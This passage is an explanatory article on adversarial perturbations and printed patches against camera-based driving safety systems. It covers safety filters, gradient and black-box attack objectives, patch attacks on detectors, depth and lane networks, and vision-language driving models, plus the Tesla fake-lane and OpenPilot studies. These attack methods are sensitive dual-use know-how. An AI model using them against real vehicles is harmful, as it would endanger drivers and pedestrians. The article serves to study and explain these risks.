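# Adversarial images and physical patches against vision-based safety systems

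## How does a camera image become a safety decision?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a neural network give a wrong output. In an image, it may be a shift in pixel values too slight for a person to notice, or a plainly visible pattern printed and stuck to a sign or the road. Driver-assistance systems, drones and robots rely on image-processing networks to locate lanes, signs and obstacles. Many research designs also include safety software that can override a dangerous command or warn the driver, and many cars already on the road have a simpler form of it. This software relies on the network's output, so an attacker who can corrupt that output may not need to tamper with the software itself.

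### From the camera to the brakes

Lane keeping and braking are convenient examples because each depends largely on one number. For lane keeping it is the car's offset from the centre of its lane, and for braking it is the distance to whatever is in front. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) simulates a car that gets both numbers from camera images. One neural network, YOLO, detects the vehicle ahead, and another, LaneNet, finds the lane markings. The perception software uses their outputs to estimate the distance and the offset. A controller then converts the estimates into a throttle and a brake setting, each between 0 and 1, and a steering command between −1 (full left) and +1 (full right). The actuators carry out the commands, the car moves, and the camera takes its next image from a slightly different position.

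Control engineers call the quantities that describe the vehicle and its surroundings the state, x. Here the state includes position, speed and heading as well as offset and distance. The values that perception reports for those quantities are the state estimate, x̂. One step of the whole cycle is

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( P(x(t), e) ) )

where P is perception, g the controller, f the physics of the car, and e the conditions, such as rain, fog or low light, that affect what the camera records. This cycle is the closed loop: perception drives control, control moves the vehicle, and the movement changes the next image. An error in one frame may vanish when the next frame arrives. An error that persists can carry the car somewhere it should not be.

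The first step reduces an image of hundreds of thousands of values to the handful that the controller receives. If LaneNet places the lane centre half a metre too far to the left, the resulting offset is still an ordinary number, and the mistake can't be detected from that number alone.

A safety filter can sit between the controller and the actuators, where it checks each proposed action against a safety condition and replaces the action if the condition fails. Production cars have simpler safety logic of this general kind. Lane departure warning alerts the driver when the car is about to cross a marking without the indicator on, leaving the driver to look at the road and decide whether to act. Automatic emergency braking acts by itself. It typically estimates the time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed, and brakes when that time gets too short. A car that approaches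 a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second from 50 metres away has 2.5 seconds. Both systems use thresholds that engineers tune by testing, whereas research on safety filters aims for a proof that the vehicle never enters an unsafe state.

### Safe sets and barrier functions

The proof requires a definition of "safe". *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines the safe set as {x : h(x) ≥ 0}, where h is a function of the state x that serves as a safety margin. The margin is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary, and negative outside it.

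Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, had already worked out both driving examples. A lane in the United States is 12 feet wide and a typical car 6 feet, which leaves the centre of the car 3 feet, or about 0.9 metres, to stray on either side. For following distance they take the rule of thumb "half the speedometer" (72 km/h calls for 36 metres). With distance D in metres and speed v in metres per second, the rule is D ≥ 1.8v, and the margin is

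h(x) = D − 1.8v.

A margin that is positive now may be negative a second later, so the filter also has to limit how fast it shrinks. This is the barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly close to it, and not at all at h = 0. If α(h) = γh for some constant γ, the margin can decay no faster than exponentially, an interpretation given in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021). Some earlier versions of the idea required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. This is much stricter than necessary for safety, because it would forbid a car at constant speed from closing the gap to a slower one ahead, even from 150 metres away.

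A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state, some available action satisfies the barrier condition. The central theorem in the 2019 paper is that any sufficiently smooth controller which always picks such an action keeps the vehicle in the safe set for good, provided that it starts there and that the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. The filter's job is then small. It takes the action that the ordinary controller proposes and finds the closest action that is allowed:

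minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged. For many vehicle models the condition is linear in the action u, so choosing the action is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve very quickly. Ames and colleagues report that solving it took an average of 0.4 milliseconds on a modified Segway's small onboard computer.

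Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, with no air resistance and α(h) = h. The distance shrinks by 20 metres every second, so with acceleration a the margin h changes at the rate −20 − 1.8a. The barrier condition becomes a ≤ (h − 20)/1.8. At a distance of 60 metres, the margin is 24 and the car may hold its speed or accelerate at up to 2.2 m/s². At 50 metres, the margin is 14 and the limit is −3.3 m/s². If the cruise controller commands a constant speed at that point, the filter substitutes braking at 3.3 m/s². It leaves a command to brake harder unchanged.

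Real vehicles have limits on braking and steering, and here the design of h becomes more delicate. The obvious margin for lane keeping is 0.9 − |y|, where y is the offset. But a car cannot stop drifting sideways in an instant. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues therefore subtracts the sideways distance that the car needs to stop its drift:

h(x) = 0.9 − sgn(ẏ)·y − ẏ²/(2a_max)

where ẏ is the sideways speed, sgn(ẏ) is its sign, and a_max is the largest sideways acceleration allowed. Suppose that a_max is 2 m/s² and the car is half a metre right of centre. Drifting right at 1 metre per second, it has a margin of 0.15 and can still stay in the lane. At 1.5 metres per second the margin is −0.16. The car is inside its lane and yet no permitted steering command will keep it there. The braking case needed a similar repair: the first version, in simulation, produced accelerations beyond typical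 comfort limits, so the revised barrier function contains only states from which the allowed amount of braking suffices. A consequence for an attacker is that the filter now depends on more than one estimate. It needs the sideways speed as well as the offset, and a camera system has to infer speed from how the lane shifts between images.

### Shields and reachability filters

A shield does the same job using a discrete model of states and rules instead of a differential equation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The shield either gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the program's choice if it is unsafe. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a formal rule, such as "never jump the red light",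 and a coarse model of the environment. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the computation for the worst-case version. The computation starts with the unsafe states, such as a collision, and works backwards, marking as dangerous every state from which the environment could force an unsafe one whatever the vehicle does. When no more states qualify, the rest are safe, and the shield permits only actions that keep the vehicle in those states. A shield therefore slows a car long before it reaches a cliff edge, because reacting at the edge would be too late.

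Reachability filters calculate the safe set differently. For each state, they compute how close the vehicle would come to failure if it acted as safely as possible from then on. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines this value function, V(x), as the largest achievable value of the minimum distance to failure along the vehicle's future path. Some sequence of actions keeps the vehicle safe if and only if V(x) ≥ 0, so the states that meet this condition form the largest possible safe set. The paper's simplest filter leaves the ordinary controller alone while V(x) is positive and switches to the safest available action when it reaches zero. This interferes as little as possible, but abrupt switching can make the motion jerky, and a barrier-function filter usually gives smoother corrections. In the paper's racetrack example, the safe region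 shrinks away from the track edges as speed rises. The drawback of reachability filters is that they can require a lot of computation, because the standard numerical method divides the state space into a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these theorems concern the true state x, but a filter in a moving car has only an estimate, x̂. It computes h(x̂) or V(x̂), or looks up x̂ in the shield's table, and the proof applies only if x̂ equals x or the filter accounts for a known bound on the difference. Rober, Rose and How (2026) observe in *GUARDIAN* that most work on safety filters assumes perfect state information. Miao and colleagues state this formally as the assumption of a "perfect observer", then study what happens when it fails. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a filter in practice needs not only a correct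 optimisation but also fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, feasible corrective actions, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

An image attack breaks the assumption at the earliest possible point. In the braking example, if the obstacle is 50 metres away and the network outputs 60, the filter lets the car hold its speed. The optimisation is correct and the theorem is still true, but they apply to a car ten metres further from the obstacle than the real one.

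Rober and colleagues simulate the whole process from camera image to vehicle movement. An aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second while a neural network estimates its offset and heading from images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Under normal conditions, the network and a simple steering rule keep the aircraft on the runway from most starting positions. When small perturbations are added to the images and there is no safety filter, the aircraft can leave the runway. Leaving the runway is a system-level effect, meaning a change in what the vehicle does rather than a wrong output from the network.

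Assuming a bound on the error is weaker than assuming perfect knowledge, but a justified bound has to cover the images an attacker might use. An engineer can run the network on thousands of test images and find that the offset is never wrong by more than, say, 20 centimetres. That result supports the bound only for images like those in the test, and an attacker looks for images unlike them.

A car's vulnerability to misleading images also depends on which sensor supplies each part of the state. In the 2016 work by Ames and colleagues, the distance to the car ahead comes from radar, so a misleading image would not affect it. In the simulated car of Miao and colleagues, that distance comes from the camera. Even if both cars used the same barrier function, only the second would be exposed.

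Ames and colleagues point out that a control barrier function also draws the vehicle back towards the safe set if noise or modelling error pushes it out. This helps after a bump or a gust, but much less when the estimate x̂ is corrupted, because the filter calculates the correction from that same estimate.

### Random error and chosen error

Perception can fail without an attacker. Miao and colleagues studied causes such as rain and fog, and found 45 simulated driving scenarios, across different roads and weather, in which the original system broke its safety requirement. Engineers have good methods for handling such errors. They can average over several frames, compare sensors, or estimate how often failures happen and design for that rate. Probabilistic shields also serve this purpose. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests assuming that a sensor fails with a certain probability,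 and then keeping the probability of disaster below a threshold.

Safety calculations that assume random errors can fail against an adversary. Suppose that a detector misses a stopped car in one frame out of a hundred, and that the misses are independent. The probability of ten misses in a row is then one in 10²⁰, and a filter that waits for a second look is quite safe. But a patch on the back of the car is present in all ten frames, so the misses are no longer independent. An attacker can also choose errors that always push towards the edge of the lane, so that averaging does not cancel them, and can time them for when the safety margin is smallest. Random-error models are still useful, since fog will remain more common than sabotage, but they do not measure the risk from an attacker. An attacker needs only one image on which the system always fails, and such an image can exist even when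 the average failure rate is low.

### Kinds of attack

Attacks differ in where the change enters the pipeline. A digital perturbation alters the pixels after the camera has recorded them and before the network receives them. Researchers normally limit it with a perturbation bound, ε, which is the largest change they assume the attacker can make, measured in a stated norm. Rober and colleagues use the maximum norm, ‖Δy‖∞ ≤ ε, so no single pixel value may change by more than ε. In the runway example ε is 0.021, or about five steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. To make such a change in a real car, an attacker needs access to the data between camera and network, and someone with that access may well have easier ways to cause a crash. Digital attacks are therefore useful mainly for measuring how badly the network can fail.

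A physical patch is a printed or displayed pattern in the scene that acts as an adversarial perturbation when a camera captures it. The attacker needs access only to the road, a sign or another vehicle, not to the car itself, but has less precise control because the same pattern has to work as distance, angle and lighting change. A patch changes a limited region of the image by a large amount, so limits on its size and position describe it better than a small per-pixel ε. A proof that a defence withstands every five-step change to every pixel may therefore not apply to a sticker.

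Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's internal parameters and can calculate which changes move the output most, while a black-box attacker has to experiment with inputs and outputs or practise on a similar network. In the runway attack, which is digital and white-box, the attacker picks a false state and searches for the permitted perturbation that brings the estimate closest to it. Knowing the parameters makes an attack easier to find but does not enlarge the set of permitted images, so a valid proof that covers every perturbation within ε holds against both kinds of attacker. A test against black-box attacks alone does not show what a better-informed attacker could do.

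## How are adversarial images and patches made?

Attacking a neural network uses much the same mathematics as training one. During training, an algorithm measures how wrong the network's output is with a loss function L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's parameters, x for the image and y for the correct answer. It then adjusts θ to make the loss smaller. A white-box attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the image to make the loss larger. With a perturbation bound ε, the problem is

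maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where δ is the change to the image. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, y*, minimises L(θ, x + δ, y*) instead.

### Many small changes to pixels

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a change too small to see can affect a model's output. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results.

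Suppose such a model estimates a car's offset from the lane centre, in metres, from a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Each of the 10,000 weights is either +0.002 or −0.002. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, about the same bound as in the runway attack. Changing one pixel by that much moves the estimate by 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.00004 metres, or 0.04 millimetres. But the attacker can brighten every pixel that has a positive weight and darken every pixel that has a negative one. All 10,000 changes then shift the estimate in the same direction, by a total of 0.4 metres, which is nearly half the 0.9 metres that the car can stray to either side.

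Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel. They typically add up to only √10,000 = 100 times the effect of one pixel, or 4 millimetres. In general, for n pixels with average weight size m, the chosen perturbation moves the output by εmn, while the effect of noise grows only with √n. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same gap in a real network that they trained on images with random noise. The network still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial images, about as many as a network trained without noise.

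A deep network has no single list of weights, but it does have a gradient, ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The algorithm that computes gradients for training can compute this one just as cheaply. Putting the gradient in place of the weights gives the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For a linear model, this is exactly the worst perturbation within the bound. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used ε = 0.25, which is large, although people can still read the digits. In one example with GoogLeNet, a deep network that classifies photographs, ε = 0.007 changed the answer.

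Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, but this is disputed. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find exactly where one piece ends and the next begins. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should usually lie on the same piece. In the paper's tests they did not, and the network was less linear in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions. The arithmetic above still shows how much room a large image gives an attacker, but it can't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

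### Projected gradient descent

Since the gradient changes as the image changes, a single large step can miss the worst perturbation. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

x(k+1) = Π( x(k) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(k), y)) )

k is the step number, α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves any pixel outside the bound to the nearest permitted value. If ε is 0.02 and a step takes a pixel that started at 0.50 to 0.53, the projection sets it to 0.52.

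A search that only makes changes that increase the network's loss can get stuck at a local maximum, even if a higher loss is possible elsewhere. To test how much this matters, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from handwritten digits and small photographs, and they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist, so a network that withstands the search may still be unsafe.

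### From one image to many views

A digital perturbation is fitted to the pixels of one image. If someone prints the altered image and photographs it from another angle, the pattern no longer lines up with the gradient that produced it. In early experiments, a printed adversarial image could still fool a network when a phone camera viewed it almost straight on. Other researchers found that small changes of viewpoint often removed the effect, which suggested that real systems might not be at risk.

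Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with a method called expectation over transformation. They built the changes of view into the optimisation:

maximise E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

The average E runs over random transformations t, such as rotations, changes of distance and lighting, and camera noise. P is the probability that the network gives to the attacker's chosen class for the transformed adversarial image t(x′). The second term penalises visible difference from the original, with strength λ. No one can compute the average over every possible transformation, so the algorithm draws a fresh sample of them at each step and averages the gradient over that sample. For a solid object, each transformation includes drawing the object from a random viewpoint. Every pixel of the drawing is a weighted sum of points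 on the object's surface pattern, so the algorithm can trace the gradient back to the pattern.

Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 flat images under 1,000 random transformations each, and the network assigned them the target class 96.4% of the time on average. For 200 simulated solid objects the average was 83.4%, though it was much lower for some objects. They also 3D-printed two of the objects and took 100 photographs of each. The network classified a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59. Robustness to a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

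### Patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on small perturbations altogether. Their attacker replaces part of the image completely, and may use any colours there. The objective is

maximise E[ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A is the operation that applies transformation t to the patch p and inserts it into image x at location l. The average now covers images and locations as well as transformations, so the same patch has to work against any background. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance what else the camera will see.

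The linear lane model shows why so few pixels can be enough. A patch that covers 4% of the image contains 400 pixels. If the pixels beneath it are mid-grey, each can change by 0.5 in either direction, so the patch can move the estimate by 400 × 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.4 metres. This is as much as when the attacker changed all 10,000 pixels by 0.02, but a bound on the change per pixel would have to be 25 times larger to include the patch.

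Brown and colleagues showed a network a photograph of a banana on a table, which it classified as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed patch beside the banana, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster was much less effective than the patch. The researchers suggested that a classifier, which has to give a whole scene one label, learns to pick the most conspicuous object, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

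Road signs soon became the standard test. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) confined the perturbation to sticker-shaped areas on a stop sign. They averaged over real photographs of signs and computer-generated variations, because they thought simulated views alone would miss physical effects. An extra term in the objective penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Black and white stickers made a classifier label the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every lab image and in 84.8% of sampled video frames from a moving car.

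It is easy to read too much into these numbers. The lab test used only 15 camera positions, the car drove at no more than 20 mph, and the researchers had trained the classifier themselves. They also cropped each image around the sign by hand. When they cropped more randomly, the attack caused the intended error 70% of the time on average. The experiment didn't test whether a car would find the sign, which it must do before classifying it.

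### Hiding or inventing an object

A detector searches the whole scene and outputs boxes, each with a location, a confidence that it contains something, and a probability for every class. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked YOLO v2, which divides the image into a 19-by-19 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, or 1,805 in total. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to suppress all the boxes that might report it. Their objective was therefore to minimise the largest stop-sign probability in any box:

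minimise E[ max over all boxes b of P_b(stop sign) ]

Once that maximum falls below the detection threshold, the detector no longer reports the sign. To make it report a sign that isn't there, the attack first raised the confidence that a box contains some object, then the probability that the object is a stop sign.

Eykholt and colleagues' first patterns failed when the sign moved to a different part of the image, so they added random positions and rotations to the average. A full-size poster then hid the sign from the detector in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, while stickers hid it in 85.0% and 63.5%. Making the detector report signs that weren't there was less reliable, with success rates between 25% and 79% depending on the video. These results challenged earlier work suggesting that printed signs could hardly fool YOLO, but the tests covered only the detector, not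 a car's complete control system.

### Moving a distance or bending a lane

An attack that hides an object succeeds once the detector's confidence falls below the detection threshold. Distance estimates have no such threshold, and reporting 51 metres instead of 50 is a harmless error, so the attacker needs an objective that measures the size and direction of the error. An objective borrowed from a detection attack may not work at all. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, point out that merely lowering the detection probability of the car ahead does not change what cruise control does, because the controller acts on relative distance and speed. They instead try to increase the predicted distance. Their objective uses the slope of a curve fitted to that distance over time, rather than the distance itself,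 because anomaly detection might catch a sudden jump.

Some networks estimate a distance for every pixel. When they have only one camera they must infer depth from indirect cues, which *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) identifies as an inherent weakness. That work introduced printed-patch attacks on such networks in real scenes. For a later attack, *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) defines a target depth map, D_target, and measures success by the mean squared error over the pixels of a car:

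mean of (D_attacked − D_target)²

If the target is the depth of the background, a successful attack makes the car blend into the scene behind it. A different target makes the car appear closer than it is, which could cause needless braking.

According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a patch by Cheng and colleagues caused a mean depth error of more than 6 metres and succeeded 93% of the time against a 3D object detector that used the depth estimates. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) adds that the 6-metre figure comes from real driving video, with the printed patch attached to a vehicle. In the earlier braking example, where the obstacle is 50 metres away, an overestimate of 6 metres is enough that the barrier condition no longer requires any braking.

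Lane detection raises a further difficulty, because the output is a curve. Sato, Shen and colleagues dealt with this in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), the paper behind the Dirty Road Patch attack on a production lane-centring system. Ideally they would have optimised the steering angle, but the software calculates it in steps that do not provide a usable gradient. The steering does follow a desired path midway between the detected lane lines, so they used the slope of that path as a substitute:

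Σ over frames t, Σ over points d of ρ_t′(d)

Here ρ_t is the desired path in frame t, and ρ_t′(d) is its slope at point d. Raising the sum bends the path to one side, and lowering it bends the path to the other. A separate penalty limits how conspicuous the pattern is.

Averaging over views was not enough here, because expectation over transformation draws its views from a distribution chosen in advance, while the patch itself affects which views the camera will record. When a patch makes a car steer right, the next image shows more of the right-hand side of the road. Sato and colleagues therefore predicted the car's movement with a simple motion model and shifted recorded images to match. Unlike an attack on a sign classifier, an attack on a vehicle in closed loop needs something like this.

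### Attacks without the network's parameters

All the methods so far use the gradient, which a black-box attacker can't calculate directly. If the attacker can submit images and read the outputs, one option is to estimate the gradient by trial and error. Natural evolution strategies, one method of this kind, adds a small random pattern uᵢ to the current patch p, subtracts the same pattern from p, and compares the two results:

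∇J(p) ∝ Σᵢ [ J(p + σuᵢ) − J(p − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ

J is the attacker's objective and σ sets the size of the trial changes. Patterns that make a large difference to J count for more in the sum.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, used this method against three vision-language models, which take in camera images, describe the scene and recommend an action in words. They scored each candidate patch by how close the model's text was in meaning to a chosen unsafe recommendation. They report using about 6,000 queries per patch, though this count seems to leave out the several random views they averaged for each candidate. In the driving simulator CARLA, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without an attack.

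One of their patches was on a bus shelter, away from the pedestrian crossing the road. With the patch in view, one model mentioned the pedestrian in 21.2% of frames, down from 92.3%. It is not safe to assume that a patch affects only its own part of the image when a model combines the whole scene into one description. In 2017, Brown and colleagues expected patches to have only this local effect on object detectors, which may be true of some detectors.

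Attackers can also run the search in the real world. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues projected light patterns onto an object, photographed each candidate, and used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the next ones. Parts of the object disappeared from the estimated depth map. This method removes the need to simulate the projector and camera, but the attacker needs a real scene to experiment in.

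Many attackers could not query the target vehicle. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), which concerns systems that estimate depth from two cameras, distinguishes two cases. In the first, the attacker experiments on an identical vehicle and reads its outputs. The paper cites a 2021 incident in which a hacker extracted such data from a Tesla. In the second, the attacker can only build the patch on a substitute network and hope it works on the real one.

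That hope depends on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool another. Transfer is common but unreliable. When Eykholt and colleagues ran their stop-sign videos through a second detector, Faster R-CNN, the poster did as well indoors as it had on YOLO v2, hiding the sign in 85.9% of frames. Outdoors, the poster hid the sign in only 40.2% of frames and the stickers in 18.9%. Brown and colleagues had tried to improve transfer by optimising one patch over four networks. It worked on a fifth network, but reliable success required a much larger patch than a white-box attack on a single image. Their printed patch had some effect on a phone app they had not trained on, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

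### AdvAD: one patch for several detectors

AdvAD, published in April 2026, is a recent attempt to make transfer more dependable. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a single patch over two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN:

minimise Σ over detectors m of α_m L_m(p)

Each loss L_m combines the detector's average confidence in its detections with a classification term, and a smoothness term discourages noisy patterns that would print badly. The algorithm adjusts the weights α_m as it runs, giving less weight to detectors with a high loss (those the patch is failing to fool) so that they do not dominate the result. Random rotations, crops and colour changes simulate different viewing conditions. The algorithm also blanks out random parts of the patch during optimisation so that the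 effect does not depend on one small area.

The researchers measured the damage by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. A lower score means a stronger attack. They pasted patches over the objects in two standard photo collections. Any patch lowers the score by covering part of each object, so they used plain white patches and random noise as controls. The table gives the scores on the larger collection, MS-COCO, including those for AdvPatch, an earlier method that used only YOLOv5.

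| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60.1 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| AdvPatch | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

SSD is the best test of transfer because neither method used it to make the patch. AdvAD's score on SSD is 20 points below that of a white patch, so the pattern clearly carries over to an unfamiliar detector. AdvAD improves on AdvPatch by a smaller margin, 5.4 points, and by only 2.5 points on the second collection, PASCAL VOC. The comparison on Faster R-CNN favors AdvAD because only AdvAD had access to that detector.

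It is less clear which part of the design makes the attack effective. When Zhu and colleagues removed the changing weights, the detectors' scores rose by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Removing the classification term weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN but strengthened it on SSD, the unseen detector, whose score fell from 32.1 to 30.3. A component that helps against a known detector can evidently hinder transfer to a new one. Because the experiment included only one unseen detector, it can't show how well the patch would work against the range of networks in actual cars.

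The photo collections also contain everyday scenes rather than footage from a car. Zhu and colleagues did place the patches on simulated trucks in CARLA and on real objects in front of a camera. They describe the attack as robust in both settings, but they present example images and no success rates for those tests.

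## What happened when researchers attacked lane-keeping systems?

Lane-keeping software steers towards the middle of the lane its camera system detects. An attacker can try to hide a lane line, add a fake one, or bend the detected lane so that the car follows it off course. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent tried the first two attacks on a Tesla, while Sato and colleagues used the Dirty Road Patch to bend the detected lane. Both teams made a real car leave its lane, but only the Tesla was reacting to something physically on the road.

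### Fake lane lines on a Tesla

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, and its Autosteer mode keeps the car in its lane. In the tested version, a single large neural network detected lanes and performed many other visual tasks. For lanes, it produced a 640 by 416 map of confidence values for whether a lane line passed through each point. Other code joined the points into lines, discarded likely false detections and passed the result to the controller.

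The researchers had already gained full access to the car's computer, so they could feed it altered images and read the lane maps it produced. They treated the network itself as a black box because Tesla had compiled parts of it into code that they could not readily analyse. They still had far more access than a stranger at the roadside would have, but they needed it only to design the markings. They did not tamper with the car that drove over the markings.

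Hiding a lane line was difficult. Heavy digital noise on the left-hand line removed it from the lane map, but milder noise barely changed the output. Patches placed around a line on real ground also removed it from the map, though the researchers thought even their smallest version would alert a driver. They concluded that the lane detector had "good robustness", and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

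A network that can detect a worn lane line from a few fragments may also mistake other small marks for a line. When the researchers added three tiny squares to an image, the network detected a lane with high confidence.

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, turned this observation into a systematic search. The team included Keen Lab researchers and used the same model of car with the same software. They described each candidate marking by physical quantities such as its length, width, position and brightness, and used a model of the camera to work out which pixels it would change. Each candidate x then received a score:

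S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_marking(x)

V_lane is the total strength of the fake line in the network's lane map, and V_marking is the total brightness the marking adds to the camera image. A high score means a faint marking produces a confident detection.

Particle swarm optimisation worked best of the five search methods the team tried. It repeatedly adjusts a group of candidate markings, moving each one towards the best that it and the group have found so far. In one scene it found a strip 1 centimetre wide and 92 centimetres long that was only 12 levels brighter than the ground on a scale of 0 to 255. A painted lane line is typically 10 centimetres wide. Dirt made the attack harder, with the best score falling from 579 on clean, bright ground to 108 at a dirty corner. The score measures how faint a marking is in pixels, which is only a rough guide to whether a driver would notice it.

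The team then used white stickers on real ground, though they could not control the stickers' brightness as precisely. The car still detected a fake line as it approached, in both bright and dark surroundings. Detection was strongest when the sticker pointed straight ahead.

The most serious result came at a crossroads, where the real lines stop and the car must continue until they resume. With Autosteer on and nobody touching the controls, the Model S detected the markings as a lane line and swerved to follow them. It then treated the centre line as the right edge of its lane instead of the left. It ended up 5.1 metres off course and kept going in the oncoming lane, at an average speed of just over 40 km/h. Jing and colleagues describe one recorded drive and give no success rate.

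### Tesla's reply

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's response alongside its findings. Tesla said putting tape on the road or altering lane lines was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* quotes a similar statement. Tesla also mentioned security updates from 2017 and 2018, but those fixed a separate weakness that had allowed remote control of the steering. When Jing and colleagues reported their results, Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour in Autosteer mode. It stressed that drivers must pay full attention and mentioned no plan to fix the problem.

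The attack assumes that someone can alter the road, so the need to do so is no reason to think it would fail. Tesla's point about the driver is stronger, but it depends on how much time the driver has to react. Jing and colleagues write that the car moved 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds they cite for drivers' reactions to unexpected events.

That figure looks calculated rather than measured. At 40 km/h, a car travels 10.2 metres in 0.918 seconds, which moves it 5.1 metres sideways if it is already angled 30 degrees from the road. A car starting straight would need a constant sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s² to move that far in the same time, more than ordinary tyres can provide. The real swerve must have taken longer, and an attentive driver might have had time to stop it.

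Sato and colleagues objected to the Tesla work for a different reason. Its fake lines succeeded where there were no real ones, but lane centring is designed for roads that have them. Sato's team took on the harder task of pushing a car out of a properly marked lane before an attentive driver could react.

### Why one bad frame hardly matters

The researchers attacked OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai. At the time, owners could add it to more than 80 car models by mounting a camera unit behind the windscreen. Most of the tests used version 0.7.0, released in December 2019. Its lane detector processes 20 frames a second, and a controller converts each result into a desired steering angle. The software then moves the steering towards that angle by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. Production systems typically have such a limit, both for stability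 and because the steering mechanism has physical constraints.

Five of these small steps fit between camera frames, so a false lane in a single frame can turn the steering wheel by at most 1.25 degrees, even if the controller commands 90. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph (72 km/h) this moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres before the next frame.

A rough calculation with typical car dimensions gives the same answer. If the front wheels turn by one fifteenth as much as the steering wheel, they turn by 0.083 degrees. With 2.7 metres between the axles, the car follows a curve with a radius of about 1.9 kilometres. In the 1 metre it travels between frames, it departs from a straight line by 1²/(2 × 1,900) metres, or about 0.26 millimetres.

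The picture changes if every frame is wrong in the same direction. The steering angle then grows steadily, the car's heading changes faster and faster, and the sideways distance y increases with the cube of time:

y ≈ v²ct³/6

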